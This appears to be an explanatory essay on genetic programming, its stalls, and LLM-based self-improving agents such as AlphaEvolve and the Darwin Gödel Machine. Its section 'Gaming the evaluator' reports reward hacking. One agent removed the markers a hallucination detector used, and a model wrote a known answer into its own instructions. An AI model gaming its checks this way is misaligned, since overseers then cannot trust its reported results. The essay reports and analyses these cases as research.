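Prizes are an imperfect measure. The judges limit how many they give, and the first contests could reward work that had accumulated over several years. The list also ends only three years after Koza's forecast. Still, the decline in physical devices is striking, because those results had made Koza's method famous. Devices designed with other evolutionary methods kept winning prizes, including oscillators in 2006 and optical fibres in 2007, both designed with genetic algorithms.

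### Bloat

More computing helps less if most of it goes into programs that grow longer without getting better. Researchers have known about this growth, called bloat, since the early days of genetic programming. Langdon let runs continue for thousands of generations, instead of the usual 50 or so, to see where it leads (*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, 2017).

The task was the 6-multiplexer, a logical function with six inputs, two of which select one of the other four as the output. A program's score was the number of the 64 possible input combinations it got right. In a typical run with 500 programs, the whole population first reached a perfect score in generation 312. The programs kept growing until generation 5,355, when one reached the limit of a million items and the run ended. Only about 500 items in an average program had any effect on its output.

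A short example shows how the rest can be useless. D0 is one of the inputs:

`(OR useful (AND (AND D0 (NOR D0 D0)) junk))`

NOR of D0 with itself reverses D0, so the inner AND combines D0 with its opposite and always gives 0. The outer AND is then 0 too, whatever the junk contains. The junk can therefore grow to any size without changing the output, which depends only on the useful part.

The junk protects the program's offspring. If crossover cuts a large program at random, it will probably replace some junk and leave the child as good as its parent. A small program has fewer harmless places to cut. Langdon found that when two perfect parents had a worse child, the parent that supplied most of the child's code was smaller than average in 90% of cases. Selection removed these children, so it favoured large programs even though the fitness measure ignored size.

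This pressure can even work against better solutions. In *Dynamics of Evolutionary Robustness*, Piszcz and Soule found that a population evolving to fit a formula to data moved away from good but fragile programs towards sturdier programs with lower fitness.

Size limits limit bloat, but they don't make long, useful programs easier to find. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) examined programs of up to 200 items. Each added item roughly doubled the number of possible programs, so about half of all possible programs had the maximum length, but a smaller share of the longer programs worked. In practice, programs stayed short. In 2005, *Going back to our roots* put the complexity of useful applications at the equivalent of 50 to 250 lines of code.

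### Crossover that breaks working parts

Crossover is supposed to combine good parts from two parents, but it can also cut through them. Langdon's multiplexer run lets us estimate how often this happened in the 500 generations after every program became perfect. 99.6% of crossovers changed only code beneath a constant, like the junk in the example, and about 0.4% of those children were worse. The remaining crossovers made a worse child about 40% of the time.

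No child could beat a perfect score, so these figures can't show how often crossover would have found an improvement. They do show a problem with long runs, in which the working part of the program became very stable because crossover rarely reached it. When crossover did reach it, it often did damage.

Earlier in a run, programs contain less junk code, so crossover is more likely to cut into code that matters. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) describes experiments in which Riccardo Poli and Langdon tracked patterns shared by many programs and found that crossover often broke them at the start of a run. They also tried one-point crossover, which cuts both parents at a matching place. At first it broke as many patterns as the standard method, but it became much less disruptive as the run went on. A better variation operator can therefore reduce the damage, but people designed this one.

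### Changes that never reach the output

A change can have no effect on the output even when it is in code that feeds into it. Adding 3 and 5 gives 8, but so does adding 2 and 6, so replacing one pair with the other doesn't change the result. Multiplying by zero removes every difference. In a deeply nested program, the effect of a change has to survive many such steps to reach the output.

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often changing a value inside an evolved program changes its output. He evolved ten programs, with between 771 and 131,159 items each, to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. While each program ran, he replaced the value at one item with a random number and checked the output, then repeated this for every item and every test. The output stayed the same after 99.7% of the 9,743,720 replacements.

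Adding 1 to each value had nearly the same effect as replacing it with a random number, so the size of the change hardly mattered, but its depth did. The share of changes that still had an effect fell a hundredfold every 14 to 23 levels, and most of the changes that reached the output began within four to nine levels of it.

Bloat might explain this, since these evolved programs were full of junk, but depth alone can have a similar effect. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon (2022) generated formulas at random, with up to 750,000 additions and multiplications, and found that changes deep inside them seldom affected fitness, even with 1,501 tests. When a change has no effect on the fitness score, selection can't favour it, even if it is an improvement.

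Langdon suggested that large evolved systems would have to consist of many shallow modules. His explanation may apply less to Koza's circuits than to formulas, because an instruction deep in a circuit-building program still adds a component that can affect the output directly.

### Slower progress in very long runs

These limits slow a run but do not necessarily stop it. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, asked whether a population would keep improving if a perfect score was hard to reach. Their target was the curve x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x², and fitness was a program's average distance from it at 48 points.

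In ten runs with 4,000 programs each, the best program typically improved more than a thousand times over several thousand generations, by smaller and smaller amounts. In most runs the average error fell below 0.0001. All ten runs stopped because a program reached 15 million items. The target can be written as (x³ − x)², which takes only 15 items, so much of the growth refined an approximation that a very short program could have replaced.

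With only 48 programs per generation, some runs lasted a million generations and produced programs of nearly 400 million items. In the later *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022) reached two billion items. They still observed innovation, but concluded that the programs' depth limited it.

In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved programs to predict an irregular series of numbers. The programs were lists of instructions instead of trees, and the runs lasted up to 100,000 generations. He typically found hundreds of improvements in the later stages of the runs.

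The multiplexer runs plateaued because they had reached the maximum score, 64 out of 64, which more computing could not have raised. The curve-fitting runs still had room to improve and kept improving, but with diminishing returns. Both used small test problems, so they are better evidence of how the method behaves than of what it can achieve in engineering.

### The cost of testing

Fitness tests usually take up almost all the computer time in genetic programming. Langdon pointed out that this work is reduced to one noisy bit of information per candidate, namely whether it has offspring.

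Testing more programs can still be worthwhile. In the Fibonacci problem, only 1.3% of runs with 2,000 programs per generation succeeded, compared with about 47% of runs with 50,000. A 25-fold increase in programs per generation raised the success rate about 36-fold.

Researchers have also found ways to do less testing. Some systems stop testing two programs once the winner is clear. Langdon's software reused a parent program's results when testing its child and recalculated only what had changed. Most changes faded out quickly, which slowed learning but meant that by generation 1,000 of the Fibonacci runs, the software had to evaluate only 2.9% of the items.

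With such shortcuts, one of Langdon's runs did the equivalent of 1.1 trillion operations per second. Koza's group would have found it harder to save time this way, because changing one component can alter the voltages throughout a circuit. People wrote the shortcuts, so they are another outside improvement.

### Fitness without partial credit

The low-pass filter could evolve from a single capacitor because a poor filter scored better than none. Some tasks, such as parity, don't reward partial solutions in this way. Parity is a standard test problem in which a program must decide whether an odd number of its inputs are 1.

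Suppose a program handles the first nine of ten inputs correctly but ignores the tenth. Changing the tenth input always changes the right answer but never changes the program's answer, so the program is right in exactly 512 of the 1,024 cases. A program that always answers "no" gets the same score. Selection based on the number of correct answers therefore gives the partial solution no advantage, and it is no more likely to be preserved.

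*Genetic Programming with Local Scoring* (Vistrup, 2022) proposed giving every expression in a program its own score, to locate faulty code more precisely. A small implementation evolved correct programs for several tasks involving whole numbers and lists, including some that existing techniques could not solve. This changes the evaluator, and it may help where better crossover would not. But the tasks were still small functions that a beginning programmer might write.

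### What researchers in the field said

In 2010 Koza predicted a growing flow of results from genetic programming, but some leading researchers were less optimistic. That year O'Neill, Vanneschi and colleagues wrote in *Open issues in genetic programming* that the field had to solve its problems before the method could become "a trusted mainstream member of the computational problem solving toolkit".

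It was also difficult to tell how much the method was improving. *Better GP Benchmarks* (White, McDermott and colleagues, 2013) reported a survey of researchers, who broadly agreed that the field needed better test problems and more rigorous experiments. They discouraged a large standard set of tests but supported a blacklist of common problems with serious flaws. If a new technique does well only on a flawed problem, its success is weak evidence that it will work on harder tasks. Some apparent progress may therefore have been an artefact of the tests, and some real progress may have gone unnoticed. This criticism is more than a decade old, so it describes the field at the time of Koza's forecast and not necessarily its current practice.

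### Where the method kept producing results

One of genetic programming's clearest successes after 2005 was in pure mathematics. Lee Spector and his colleagues used it to search for formulas that represent particular functions in finite algebras, which are small systems of objects with their own rules for combining them. Exhaustive search finds the shortest formula but takes astronomically long except in the simplest cases, while a known construction is fast but usually produces astronomically long formulas. According to Kannappan and colleagues, genetic programming beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude in either time or size. Spector co-wrote that survey, so the comparison is partly his own account. The work won the top prize in 2008 and later led to new mathematical theory.

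Work on software repair won prizes in 2009 and 2012. The search starts from a human-written program that nearly works, and tests determine whether a change has fixed the fault. The 2012 winner evolved lists of edits instead of whole programs, so a repair can be very short even when the program is long. Suppose a program has 1,000 statements and the repair is to copy one of them to another place. There are about a million such edits, far fewer than the number of possible 1,000-statement programs. If the failing test runs only 50 of the statements and the search makes changes only there, about 50,000 edits remain.

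Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, also suits genetic programming. Evaluating a formula takes only arithmetic, a nearly correct formula gets partial credit, and users often want a short formula. Work of this kind on iterated functions won a prize in 2010.

These successes came under conditions like those Koza listed for productive use of genetic programming, including a clear objective, a good simulator, a solution whose shape is unknown, and a user who will accept an approximate answer or values small improvements.

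### Competition from language models

Koza hoped that genetic programming would let people obtain a program by describing what it should do. Language models now offer a more direct way to do this, because a user can describe a task in words without choosing the operations or designing a fitness measure.

A standard genetic programming run learns about the task only from test scores, while a language model has already learned from code that people wrote. This gives the model a large advantage on ordinary software, but the advantage should be smaller where there are few human examples and testing candidates takes little computing, as in the algebra problem. A fair comparison would give both methods the same tests and count the computing used to train the model.

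Researchers have also begun to combine genetic programming with language models. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes systems in which a language model makes the changes to programs in a genetic programming loop. These changes take the code's meaning into account and produce coherent programs in ordinary programming languages, whereas traditional mutation swaps pieces of code without regard to what they do. The language model replaces one of the weakest parts of the older method, but it comes from outside the evolutionary search.

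### What levelled off, and why

Koza's group became famous for evolving circuits, lenses and other devices to match human inventions, and this work levelled off most clearly. Research on genetic programming continued, as did its use in mathematics and software.

Genetic programming levelled off partly because larger designs required more tests and long programs made useful changes harder to find. But Koza's results were still improving when his hardware record ended in 2002, so there is no sign that his group had reached the most complex device its method could design.

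Lack of demand probably mattered too. Manufacturers had little use for copies of old filters, and once the group had shown it could match existing designs, more matches would have added little. Competition from other evolutionary methods may explain some of the lost prizes, but language models came too late to explain a change that was visible by 2013. The role of funding is harder to judge because Koza's survey reports computing power but not budgets.

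## Can evolutionary search improve its own search procedure?

Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to evolve the rules for crossover and mutation, which standard genetic programming keeps fixed. More recently, others have used a language model to make the changes, and some have let the model rewrite the program that controls it.

### Operators that evolve

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), proposed applying genetic programming to itself. One population of programs works on the problem, a second contains the procedures that breed the first, a third breeds the second, and so on. The thesis lists Eurisko among its keywords. In a set of slides, Schmidhuber (2017) called it the first concrete design for an AI that recursively improves itself, although Eurisko had edited its own heuristics years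 earlier. He also gave a general recipe in which code may modify itself freely, but an outer framework keeps only the useful modifications. Because he offered a design, it remained open whether the idea could beat ordinary genetic programming with the same amount of computation.

In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, Edmonds (2001) tested a version with one evolving population of operators. Each operator is a small tree, like the programs it changes. It receives two parents, each with one randomly chosen point, and its instructions can move that point, cut the tree there or graft one parent onto the other. Half of an ordinary crossover can be written with only three items in this language. Edmonds scored each operator by the average change it made to programs' fitness. A fixed set of ten operators bred the evolving ones, because a hierarchy of operators breeding other operators has to end in either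 a fixed level or a population that breeds itself.

The first trials failed because the operators quickly made the programs too similar. To find out why, Edmonds applied 200 random operators to a population of 10,000 programs. Average fitness rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than selection alone would have achieved, and the spread of fitness fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Operators equivalent to half a crossover lowered fitness by about 2% on average, but they preserved variety. A good operator can therefore lower average fitness, because its value lies in occasional large improvements. Edmonds removed the instructions that reduced variety the most.

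The scoring also favoured operators that did nothing. An operator that only copies a parent produces a child with the same fitness, while most operators that change the parent produce a less fit child, so the copying operators took over the population until Edmonds penalized them.

After these repairs, he compared the method with ordinary genetic programming on a parity problem with four inputs, running each 14 times.

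| | Ordinary | Evolving operators |
|---|---|---|
| Programs per generation | 600 | 600 |
| Evolving operators | 0 | 200 |
| Generations to a perfect program, best run | 93 | 36 |
| Evaluations, best run | 55,800 | 28,800 |

The evaluation count includes the new method's operators as well as its programs, so its best run took about half as much computation. But the best of 14 runs may not be typical. The runs with evolving operators improved quickly and then stopped, while the ordinary runs kept improving, though more and more slowly. When Edmonds limited the depth of programs, progress ended after about 30 generations, and the operators that remained did little more than copy. He called the results preliminary and expected the method to be more brittle than ordinary genetic programming.

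*Towards Practical Autoconstructive Evolution* (Spector, 2010) describes programs that each contain code for solving the problem and code for making their own children, with no separate population of operators. A change to a program's child-making code alters how its descendants vary. People still write the tests, the rules for survival and the interpreter for Push, the simple language the programs use. Some versions also need a rule against lineages that just copy themselves.

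The early autoconstructive systems were weak problem solvers and hard to compare with ordinary genetic programming. A 2016 system, AutoDoG, solved some hard problems, including a text-editing task that many earlier attempts had failed to solve. That shows the approach can work, but not that it is more efficient. In 2017 Spector himself said the approach was like genetic programming but "harder and less successful", though perhaps with greater potential.

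### What it costs to judge an operator

Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing a concept, and the ratio can be much larger for a variation operator.

Suppose a circuit takes one second to simulate, and 1% of the circuits made by the current operator are improvements. A new operator would raise this to 1.5%. In 100 attempts, we would expect one improvement from the old operator and one or two from the new one, so luck would hide the difference. For the expected difference to be twice its standard error, each operator has to make about

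*n* = 4 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 3,950 circuits.

It therefore takes one second to judge a circuit but more than an hour to judge an operator.

If one new operator in 100 is this good, finding it takes about 395,000 simulations. It then reduces the average number of simulations per improvement from 100 to 67, so it has to produce nearly 12,000 improvements to save as many simulations as it took to find. In Langdon and Banzhaf's curve-fitting runs of several thousand generations, the best program typically improved a little over a thousand times. A better operator is therefore worth finding mainly if it also works on other problems.

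This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because the circuits made during the trials are also candidates and a search can drop hopeless operators early. But the number of simulations multiplies at each higher level. Judging a rule for making operators requires judging many of the operators it makes, and with 100 operators per rule, each rule takes 395,000 simulations.

Edmonds could run far fewer. His 200 operators made 600 programs per generation, an average of three each, and he averaged each operator's score over three generations. Each score therefore depended on about nine programs, so luck probably had a large effect on which operators survived.

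### A language model as the variation operator

A language model avoids much of this effort because it has learned which changes tend to help before the search begins. *Evolution through Large Models*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, used models trained on code as what *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls "intelligent mutation operators".

Using a language model to propose changes removes some of the old limits. Suppose an improvement needs three edits that are useless separately, and random mutation gets each one right once in 100 tries. It gets all three right about once in a million tries, but a language model may write all three in one candidate. However, running the model takes far longer than swapping two subtrees. If making and testing a candidate takes 1,000 times as long, the model has to raise the hit rate more than 1,000-fold to be worthwhile. It helps most where testing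 is already slow, because the extra time is then a smaller share of the total.

Google DeepMind applied the idea to mathematics with FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024. FunSearch evolved a short function inside a program that people had written. The company followed it in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which can evolve longer programs in any programming language. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure roughly as follows:

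1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve selects earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code.
4. The computer compiles the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the process returns to step 2.

The database needs varied programs as well as high-scoring ones. AlphaEvolve can divide it into "islands", populations that evolve mostly separately. It can also keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, so that one successful design does not crowd out the rest.

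This is the usual genetic programming loop, apart from the language models. The user typically provides the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, and writing one can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find hidden constraints and the scoring that best led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Others have since built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so at least some of those results do not depend on Google's system, though the two systems did not have equal budgets. When budgets were equal, *CodeEvolve* outperformed two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems.

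### Savings on the model's own training

AlphaEvolve's uses include data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the matrix-multiplication kernels that run on AI chips, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). A kernel is a small program that does one heavily used calculation. Google DeepMind's own 2025 report on AlphaEvolve gave these gains:

| Target | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of computing resources on average |
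| A matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | 23% faster on average |
| Gemini's total training time | 1% shorter |

The last gain is a direct case of a system helping to build its successor, because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose its changes. Judging by the figures in the table, the gain is small because the kernel took up little of the training time. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if that shortened training by 1%, the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%, and saving more than that would require speeding up other parts of the process.

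Cheaper training does not by itself make the next model better at proposing changes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes reducing the cost of training from giving a later model new capabilities. If each new model found another 1% saving, training would cost about 10% less after ten models, but without any recursive gain.

### Programs that rewrite their own scaffolding

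AlphaEvolve normally improves other programs. A few systems instead try to improve their own scaffolding, the code that builds a language model's prompts, gives the model tools and determines what happens to its answers.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues described an early one in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). It begins with an "improver", a short program that takes a solution to some task and uses a language model to look for a better one. An improver is also code, so it can take itself as the solution to improve:

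*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

Here *L* is the language model and *û* is the meta-utility, which scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to other tasks. Each round, the current improver rewrites its own code, and the result becomes the improver for the next round.

The recursive procedure assumes that a program good at improving other solutions will also be good at improving itself. It can't change the language model, the tasks or the meta-utility, and its results depended strongly on the model. Over several rounds, average performance rose with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5.

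### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and builds an archive of its descendants. It runs for 80 rounds, each roughly as follows:

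1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which creates a child.
4. Test the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code.

The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few children. If an agent solves a fraction *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its weight in the draw is

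*w* = 1 / [(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × (1 + *n*)].

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves 20% of its tasks. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker agents, which may lead to better ones later.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, which contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. They compared the full system with one in which the original agent made all the changes, one that always chose the best agent as parent, and one that kept only the latest working agent.

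| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Cost of a SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | $22,000 |
| Original agent makes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% | $10,000 |
| Always chooses the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not given |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | $10,000 |

The comparison supports both the archive and self-modification, but the full system cost more than twice as much as the two baselines whose costs are known. The original agent could have made many more changes with another $12,000, but Zhang and colleagues reported that its gains had tapered off early, so the extra money might not have closed the gap.

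The Polyglot scores also come from only 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the score still more than doubled, from 14.2% for the starting agent to 30.7% for the best evolved agent. The best agent's drop from 38.0% is unsurprising, because choosing the best of many agents on a small test partly selects for luck.

In the SWE-bench run, the system improved its file-editing tool so that the agent could replace a few lines instead of a whole file. It also added retries for failed tasks and a step in which a model chooses among several solutions. These changes usually help, but some raise the score by using more computing per task. The baselines do not include the starting agent with the same number of attempts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better scaffolding and how much from extra samples.

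Zhang and colleagues did test what happened with other language models:

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
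| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On Polyglot, giving the starting agent Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score to 32.0%, slightly more than the entire evolutionary run had achieved with o3-mini. The evolved scaffolding barely improved the score with that model. On SWE-bench, by contrast, a newer Claude model did no better than the older one with the original scaffolding, but much better with the evolved scaffolding.

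OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after finding faulty tests and evidence that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This makes the 50% score hard to interpret as a measure of programming ability. The rise from 20% is less affected, because the model and the benchmark stayed the same, but better scaffolding may have helped the model use solutions it had memorized. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, so the changes helped on more than one benchmark.

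An agent using the same Claude model with OpenHands, a human-written scaffold, scored 51.0% on the same SWE-bench tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine had therefore roughly matched the best open-source result that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, in two weeks and without a person writing the changes. The language models, the archive, the method of choosing parents, the tests and the prompt used to request improvements from o1 all stayed fixed.

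### Better edits or better selection?

If the system was improving its ability to improve itself, later agents should have made better changes than earlier ones. Rong He (2026) used the system's public records to check whether they did in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*

In the SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six, out of 58. The average change in score was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Better agents did not make better edits, and the average change fell by about 2 points for every ten generations. The edits also did not seem to address the particular failures that prompted them. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the task that o1 had examined. About 16 would have been expected if examining that task had made no difference.

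Selection can produce steady progress even from edits like these. Rong He estimates that, after removing the noise from testing, the changes in score have a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, the best of ten edits will raise the score by about 10 points on average. The search can keep that agent in an archive and start again from it. In simulations with edits that had no average benefit, the median best score was 51%, compared with 50% for the real system. Selection could therefore have been enough to produce the real system's progress, but the simulations don't show that it was the only cause.

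Self-modification had one clear advantage, which was that it produced working agents more reliably. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, and the rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the original agent made all the changes, the rate fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the code it had to edit had become less familiar. Self-modification therefore improved the designer in a way that helped its later work, but the share of working agents can rise from 43% to at most 100%, a factor of 2.3.

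The records come from one run of each version on SWE-bench. The runs used language models from 2024, and a newer model might make better edits. Rong He's test for targeted repairs would miss an edit that helped equally with every kind of failure.

A more decisive test would be expensive, for the same reason that judging an operator is expensive. With a standard deviation of 7.2, each agent would need to produce about 415 working edits for an average difference of one point between them to be twice its standard error. An attempt cost about $275 in the original run, and roughly half of the attempts worked, so the test would cost about $230,000 per agent.

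### Gaming the evaluator

Like Eurisko with its heuristic H59, these systems can raise their scores without doing the task better.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 had access to the hidden tests when it proposed an improvement, so it could have suggested code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues recognized this risk, inspected the changes and found no sign that it had. But in a side experiment that rewarded agents for not inventing the results of tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector used to find invented results.

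Rong He found a simpler case in a separate experiment, where a small language model revised its own written instructions after seeing a failed question and its correct answer. One revision included the answer. Testing on new questions exposes this kind of cheating, but it doesn't protect an evaluator that the program can modify.

### Successors

Several later systems address parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed or handled badly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents with a measure based on how well all of an agent's descendants perform. This measure is closer to what matters for self-improvement than the agent's own score, but it requires making and testing descendants first. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons across several tasks and lineages instead of one failure, and reports that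 its agents do better on new benchmarks and with other language models.

Another system, Dream-RSI, tests search policies on simulations built from the records of earlier searches and leaves the underlying coding agent unchanged, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. This takes less computation than running a new search for every policy, but the records can't show what would have happened in places the earlier searches never visited.

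Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, addressed the fixed prompt for proposing improvements. They pointed out that the original system relied on its task being programming, since an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry probably wouldn't help with that. Their new system therefore puts the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, which can edit both.

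On Polyglot, the gains were comparable to the earlier system's, so making the improver editable gave no clear advantage in programming. It did help in reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The system also gave itself a memory and a way to track its performance. When the team moved an improver from those two fields to grading mathematics solutions, it still produced better agents. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver, not from the agent that did the tasks.

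This is stronger evidence that the search rules improved than a rising score in one field would be, because the rules were useful for a different problem. Zhang and colleagues still kept the language models and evaluations fixed, and in their main experiments they also used a fixed way of choosing parents. They wrote that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

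Longer runs would help show whether the gains continue. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for only 80 rounds, compared with thousands of generations in Langdon's experiments, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper calls it an open question whether more rounds would bring further gains.

Rong He's experiments with small language models give limited evidence of a plateau. A model's starting instructions included a deliberate mistake, a rule to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten. Over eight rounds of revision, two self-editing methods raised accuracy on new questions by 13 to 15 percentage points, mostly by removing that rule. GEPA, a standard prompt-optimization method, did about as well. When the instructions started without the mistake, none of the three methods changed average accuracy by more than 0.6 points.

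## What do the stalls suggest about recursive gains from narrow optimizers?

A narrow optimizer searches for better designs in one domain, using an evaluator that someone gives it, and has no general competence outside that domain. When such a system improves itself and then levels off, each improvement may contribute too little to the next, or the system may be speeding up only part of the work. A simple model of each case shows what evidence would distinguish them. The numbers in both models are illustrative.

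### When one gain leads to the next

Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to an optimizer's ability, and every later round adds *k* times as much as the round before. If *k* is 0.5, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. For any *k* below 1, the total approaches but never exceeds

10 / (1 − *k*).

| *k* | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
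| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159 | 573 | None |

After three rounds, the totals for 0.9 and 1.1 are only 6 points apart, although the optimizer at 0.9 can never pass 100 and the one at 1.1 has no limit. An observer with noisy measurements could easily confuse them.

Shrinking gains do not prove there is a ceiling, either. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a total can grow without bound even if every round adds less than the last. If the rounds add 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on (10 divided by the number of the round), the total is only 29 after ten rounds, far behind the optimizer with a *k* of 0.9. It passes 100, but only after more than 12,000 rounds.

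Neither Eurisko nor genetic programming left data good enough to estimate *k*. The estimate requires two successive gains, which take at least three runs to measure. Lenat measured only one gain, when Eurisko repeated a task with its own new rules. AM's falling hit rate can't be used to estimate *k* because AM could not change its heuristics, so the decline occurred in a search that did not improve itself.

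Standard genetic programming has no *k* to measure, because its breeding procedure stays the same. Edmonds's evolving operators stopped improving, as they would with a *k* below 1. But his scoring also favoured operators that merely copied, so the scoring may have caused the stall.

A loop with a *k* below 1 can still be valuable if people keep contributing to it. If a person supplies an improvement worth 10 points, the loop turns it into 20 points when *k* is 0.5 and 100 when *k* is 0.9. Eurisko had this kind of help from Lenat, who occasionally entered new heuristics in the morning as well as removing bad ones, according to LessWrong's history. The program could therefore have kept improving for as long as he worked on it, even if it would soon have stopped without him.

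In this model, the loop's share of the total gain equals *k*. Lenat's 60/40 split divided the credit for a tournament win and did not compare the gains from successive rounds, so we can't conclude from it that Eurisko had a *k* of 0.4.

### When part of the work stays slow

Now suppose an optimizer speeds up only a share *p* of the work, and makes that share *s* times as fast. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

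1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

| Share of the work | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

If the optimizer's part takes up 30% of a job's time, even a perfect optimizer makes the whole job only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% takes as long as before. The optimizer may keep improving at its part for years without making the whole job much faster.

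The evidence from both systems fits this model fairly well. Koza wrote that simulators usually took more computer time than the genetic programming itself. If simulation took 90% of a run, to pick an illustrative figure, eliminating the breeding time would make the run only 1.11 times as fast. People had to write Eurisko's units for each new field. Lenat did not report how long he spent on them, but if, for illustration, that work took as long as the search, an infinitely fast Eurisko would at best have halved the project's time.

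The limit on overall speedup depends on how much of the work the optimizer can do, and that share can change. A system that takes over 90% of a job instead of 30% raises the limit from 1.43 times to 10 times without getting any better at the original 30%.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a similar model for AI research. They suppose that training depends on two processes and that AI helps to improve only one. Progress may then accelerate for a while, but it stalls once the other process accounts for most of the cost. They call this a "growth spurt". A process can also be close to a natural limit. If code already gets 50% of a chip's theoretical performance, an optimizer can at most double its speed.

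We would therefore expect a promising start followed by a stall from either a weak loop or a bottleneck. One way to distinguish them is to have people do the slow part and see whether progress resumes. Lenat's team did something like this when it gave Eurisko a language of tiles for circuits, and Eurisko found new devices. That suggests a bottleneck, though the task changed at the same time.

### Yudkowsky's explanation of Eurisko

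The best-known argument about what Eurisko's stall means took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought a self-improving AI could become vastly more capable in a short time, which the participants called "FOOM". The economist Robin Hanson doubted that it could.

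Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He considered it more recursive than human beings or natural selection because its rules could change the rules that changed other rules. He argued that it levelled off because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. Its changes were either blind or followed simple procedures, and it lacked what he called "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search space.

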